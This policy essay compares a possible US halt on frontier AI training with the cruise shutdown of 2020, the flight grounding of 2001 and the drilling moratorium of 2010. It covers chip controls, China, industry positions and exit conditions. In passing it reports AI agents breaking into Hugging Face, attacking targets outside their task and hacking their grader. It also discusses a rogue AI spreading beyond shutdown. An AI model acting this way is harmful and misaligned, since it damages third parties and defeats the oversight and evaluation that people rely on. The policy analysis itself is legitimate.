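Even perfect inspection of large training runs would not stop all AI progress, because developers can improve a finished model with further training that needs less computing, and they can use existing models to do AI research. Barnett and colleagues therefore treat training, later refinement and inference as activities that a government might have to restrict separately. A halted developer could also return with better methods and train a stronger model than the one it had put off, whereas an idle cruise ship did not become more dangerous while it waited.

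### Chips in place of ports

The CDC could stop cruises at the ports because ships have to pick up their passengers there. The nearest equivalent for AI is the supply of advanced chips, because very few companies can design or make the best ones. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf, called access to chips and the machines that make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up.

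Closing a port stops a cruise the same day, but a ban on chip sales does not stop chips that are already running. Barnett and colleagues discuss a moratorium on making new chips, which other countries could verify from satellite images and electricity use. They think it might delay dangerous AI by decades even without control of existing chips. That seems optimistic if better methods keep reducing the computing a model needs, a problem they acknowledge elsewhere.

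Data centres and the cloud companies that rent them out are the better place to enforce a quick halt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal under which cloud providers would count each customer's chip-hours and give a warning as the total approached a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. A provider that can do this can also cut off the customer's access to the chips. This approach works less well for a company like Google, which owns its data centres and would have to police itself.

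### What could move abroad

By September 2020 most large cruise ships had left US waters, and the No Sail Order no longer applied to them. A data centre can't leave the country as a ship can, but a developer can copy a model's weights abroad, rent computing there and send staff to use it. US law would hinder such a move more than it hindered the foreign-registered cruise lines, because the leading developers are American companies and Congress could write a halt that applied to their training anywhere.

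Foreign rivals are a much bigger difficulty. When MSC resumed cruises in the Mediterranean, it added no infections in Miami. A dangerous model trained in China could harm people in the United States as easily as one trained in California. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a 90-day halt would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. A 15-month halt, as long as cruises were closed to passengers, would use up all of it.

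If Anthropic is right that some of the Chinese developers' success comes from smuggled chips and American computing power in foreign data centres, Washington could slow China too by closing those routes during a halt. Anthropic cites an estimate, reported by The Decoder, that the Chinese chip maker Huawei would provide only 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The routes have been hard to close, however, and Anthropic has an interest in this argument because tighter controls would weaken its competitors.

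China might also agree to stop. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In December 2024, seventeen leading Chinese AI companies promised to test models before releasing them. These are signs that officials take the danger seriously, but preparing for an emergency is a much smaller step than giving up the AI race. The United States could halt training briefly without China, but probably not for long.

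### Did the developers stop first?

The cruise lines' suspension made the CDC's work much easier, and there have been calls for restraint inside the AI industry too. In July 2026 employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signatures according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague.

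The employees had reason to address the government as well as their employers. Each developer might prefer that all of them slow down, but a developer that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the others. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), agreement is growing that a slowdown may be necessary, but no company can risk going first. The cruise lines solved this problem through CLIA, whose members all stopped together.

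Some developers have since taken limited steps on their own. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In November Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from that month to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

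None of this is consent to a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the delay, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei wants a slower pace, enforced by law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that his proposals include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside each company and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next. Under his proposals, the government could also block training or releases. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on capability that developers could cross only after proving their safeguards.

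The companies have accepted in principle that the government should have the power to block training, so it would be awkward for them to argue in court that no such power should exist. They might still contest its use.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its own regulation to keep competitors out. He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large developer can afford but a maker of small custom models cannot. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same point about a start-up with ten employees.

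In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

Sacks has a good case against detailed compliance rules that apply to everyone, but his case against a halt on frontier training is weaker, because no ten-person start-up trains models of that size. A halt could still favour the leading company, which would keep its lead while its existing models went on earning money. Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

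Karpf's objection is a reason to have Congress write the rules rather than to have no rules. The CDC also drew on the cruise industry's panel when it designed the permit system, but it did not let the panel make the decisions.

### Incidents and forecasts

When the CDC stopped the cruise industry, it had evidence of more than 700 infections on one ship. For AI, the best-known evidence is the Hugging Face break-in, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes agents attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

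That forecast comes from one well-informed person who runs a company, and he gives no calculation for it. Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). A sceptic can add that the feared catastrophe has never been observed, so there is no rate to estimate. Epidemiologists could revise their models after each outbreak.

But the CDC was also forecasting when it stopped ships that had no known cases. Amodei reasons similarly when he says that every developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. Some measurement also backs the worry about speed. The research group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This supports preparing for a halt sooner, but it doesn't establish how likely the catastrophe is, which a court would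 ask the government about.

### What would end a halt

COVID-19 tests and vaccines gave cruises a way to resume, but nobody has an equivalent for AI. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluating models as still at an early stage, so a regulator could not simply wait for a model to pass a test before lifting the halt.

The most likely substitute is a list of conditions: evaluators find no serious misbehaviour, the weights are safe from theft, and safeguards against misuse withstand attack. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers commit in advance to specific precautions at specific levels of capability. Everyone would then at least know the conditions before a halt began. Anthropic's own delay shows the problem with leaving the conditions open. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and it decides what counts as satisfactory.

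Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argues that today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a halt should leave researchers free to experiment on existing models. But turning the power off, the easiest kind of halt to verify, would stop that work too. The cruise halt did not have this problem because scientists could develop a vaccine while the ships were idle.

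### Who loses from a delay

Cruise lines lost nearly all their income. AI developers could keep selling access to existing models during a training halt, so their immediate losses would be smaller, although they would still have to pay for idle chips. The greater harm might fall on people outside the industry, because passengers can take a cancelled cruise later but some patients could die waiting for a cure that the halt delayed. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

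Suppose future models would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths. Each month's delay in reaching that point would then mean 500,000 more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-month delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 16,000. This estimate is crude because it ignores future generations, and because a month without training need not delay a cure by a month, since clinical trials take years. But it shows why people who agree about the benefits of AI reach opposite conclusions about a pause when they disagree about the risk.

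### The grounding of aircraft in September 2001

The US government also halted civil aviation on the morning of 11 September 2001. After hijacked planes hit the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land, and about 4,500 did. Airlines began flying again two days later under stricter security, and within two weeks Congress passed a law offering them $5 billion in compensation and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees.

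The grounding is a good model for a sudden emergency. Officials did not know which other planes hijackers might have taken, so they ordered all of them to land and checked them afterwards. A government might want to do the same if agents from several developers began attacking computer networks. But controllers could see the planes on radar and talk to the pilots. Barnett and colleagues warn that a rogue AI that had spread to personal computers might be impossible to find, and they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down.

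The grounding of flights is a poor guide to a training halt lasting months, because it ended before companies had time to sue or move, and nobody had to decide whether flying was safe in general.

### The drilling moratorium of 2010

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and started a huge oil spill. At the end of May the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months, stopping work on 33 exploratory wells. Wells already producing oil kept running, much as existing AI models would under a training halt.

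Unlike the CDC, the department had a statute that expressly let it suspend drilling when there was a threat of serious harm, but it still lost in court. Companies that supplied boats and services to the rigs sued, and about two weeks later, in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the moratorium as probably arbitrary. He found that the department had not explained why the failure of one rig made all the others dangerous, and asked whether all airplanes are a danger because one was. The department's report also hurt the government's case because it had wrongly implied that outside experts endorsed the moratorium.

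A developer could make the same argument against a halt prompted by another company's incident. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of evidence about each model would help the government here, because it would force officials to do the case-by-case work that the Interior Department skipped.

The rigs stayed idle after the defeat. Within three weeks the department issued a second moratorium, which it explained more fully and based on the rigs' equipment rather than the depth of the water. It lifted the ban in October, but operators then had to meet new safety rules and show that they could contain a blowout. The first new permit for a well of the kind it had banned came only in February 2011. By then, a few rigs had left for Egypt and the Congo.

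### The nearest precedent

| | Cruises, 2020 | Aircraft, 2001 | Drilling, 2010 | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known danger at the start | Outbreaks on a few ships | Hijackings, with more possible | One blowout | Incidents with little damage, and forecasts |
| What could continue | Ships without passengers | Military and emergency flights | Existing oil production | Existing models, under most designs |
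| How officials could spot a breach | By looking at the port | Radar | Visits to the rigs | Access to chips and data centres |
| Industry's position | Had already stopped | Obeyed at once | Suppliers sued | Some leaders want to slow down, not stop |
| Legal power | General and disputed | Express | Express | Express only if a bill passes |
| Way out | Tests, vaccines and permits | Tighter security | Safety rules and proof of containment | No agreed test |
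| Length | 15 months without paying passengers | Two days | Four and a half months, then slow permits | Unknown |

The drilling moratorium is the closer precedent for the decision to halt AI training. The government generalized from one company's accident to a whole industry, stopped new projects while old ones kept running, and had to defend its reasoning under a law that clearly gave it the power. The cruise shutdown is a better guide to what happens after the first month, because it shows an industry moving from a voluntary stop to a ban and then to permits while its workers and equipment waited.

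The hardest part of the AI case is that the danger crosses borders whichever country creates it, and all three precedents leave this out. Oil companies drilling off Africa could not cause a spill in Louisiana, and foreign cruises did little to endanger people who stayed in Florida. Arms control is a better comparison on this point, and the draft treaty on superintelligence borrows from it, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras and inspectors.
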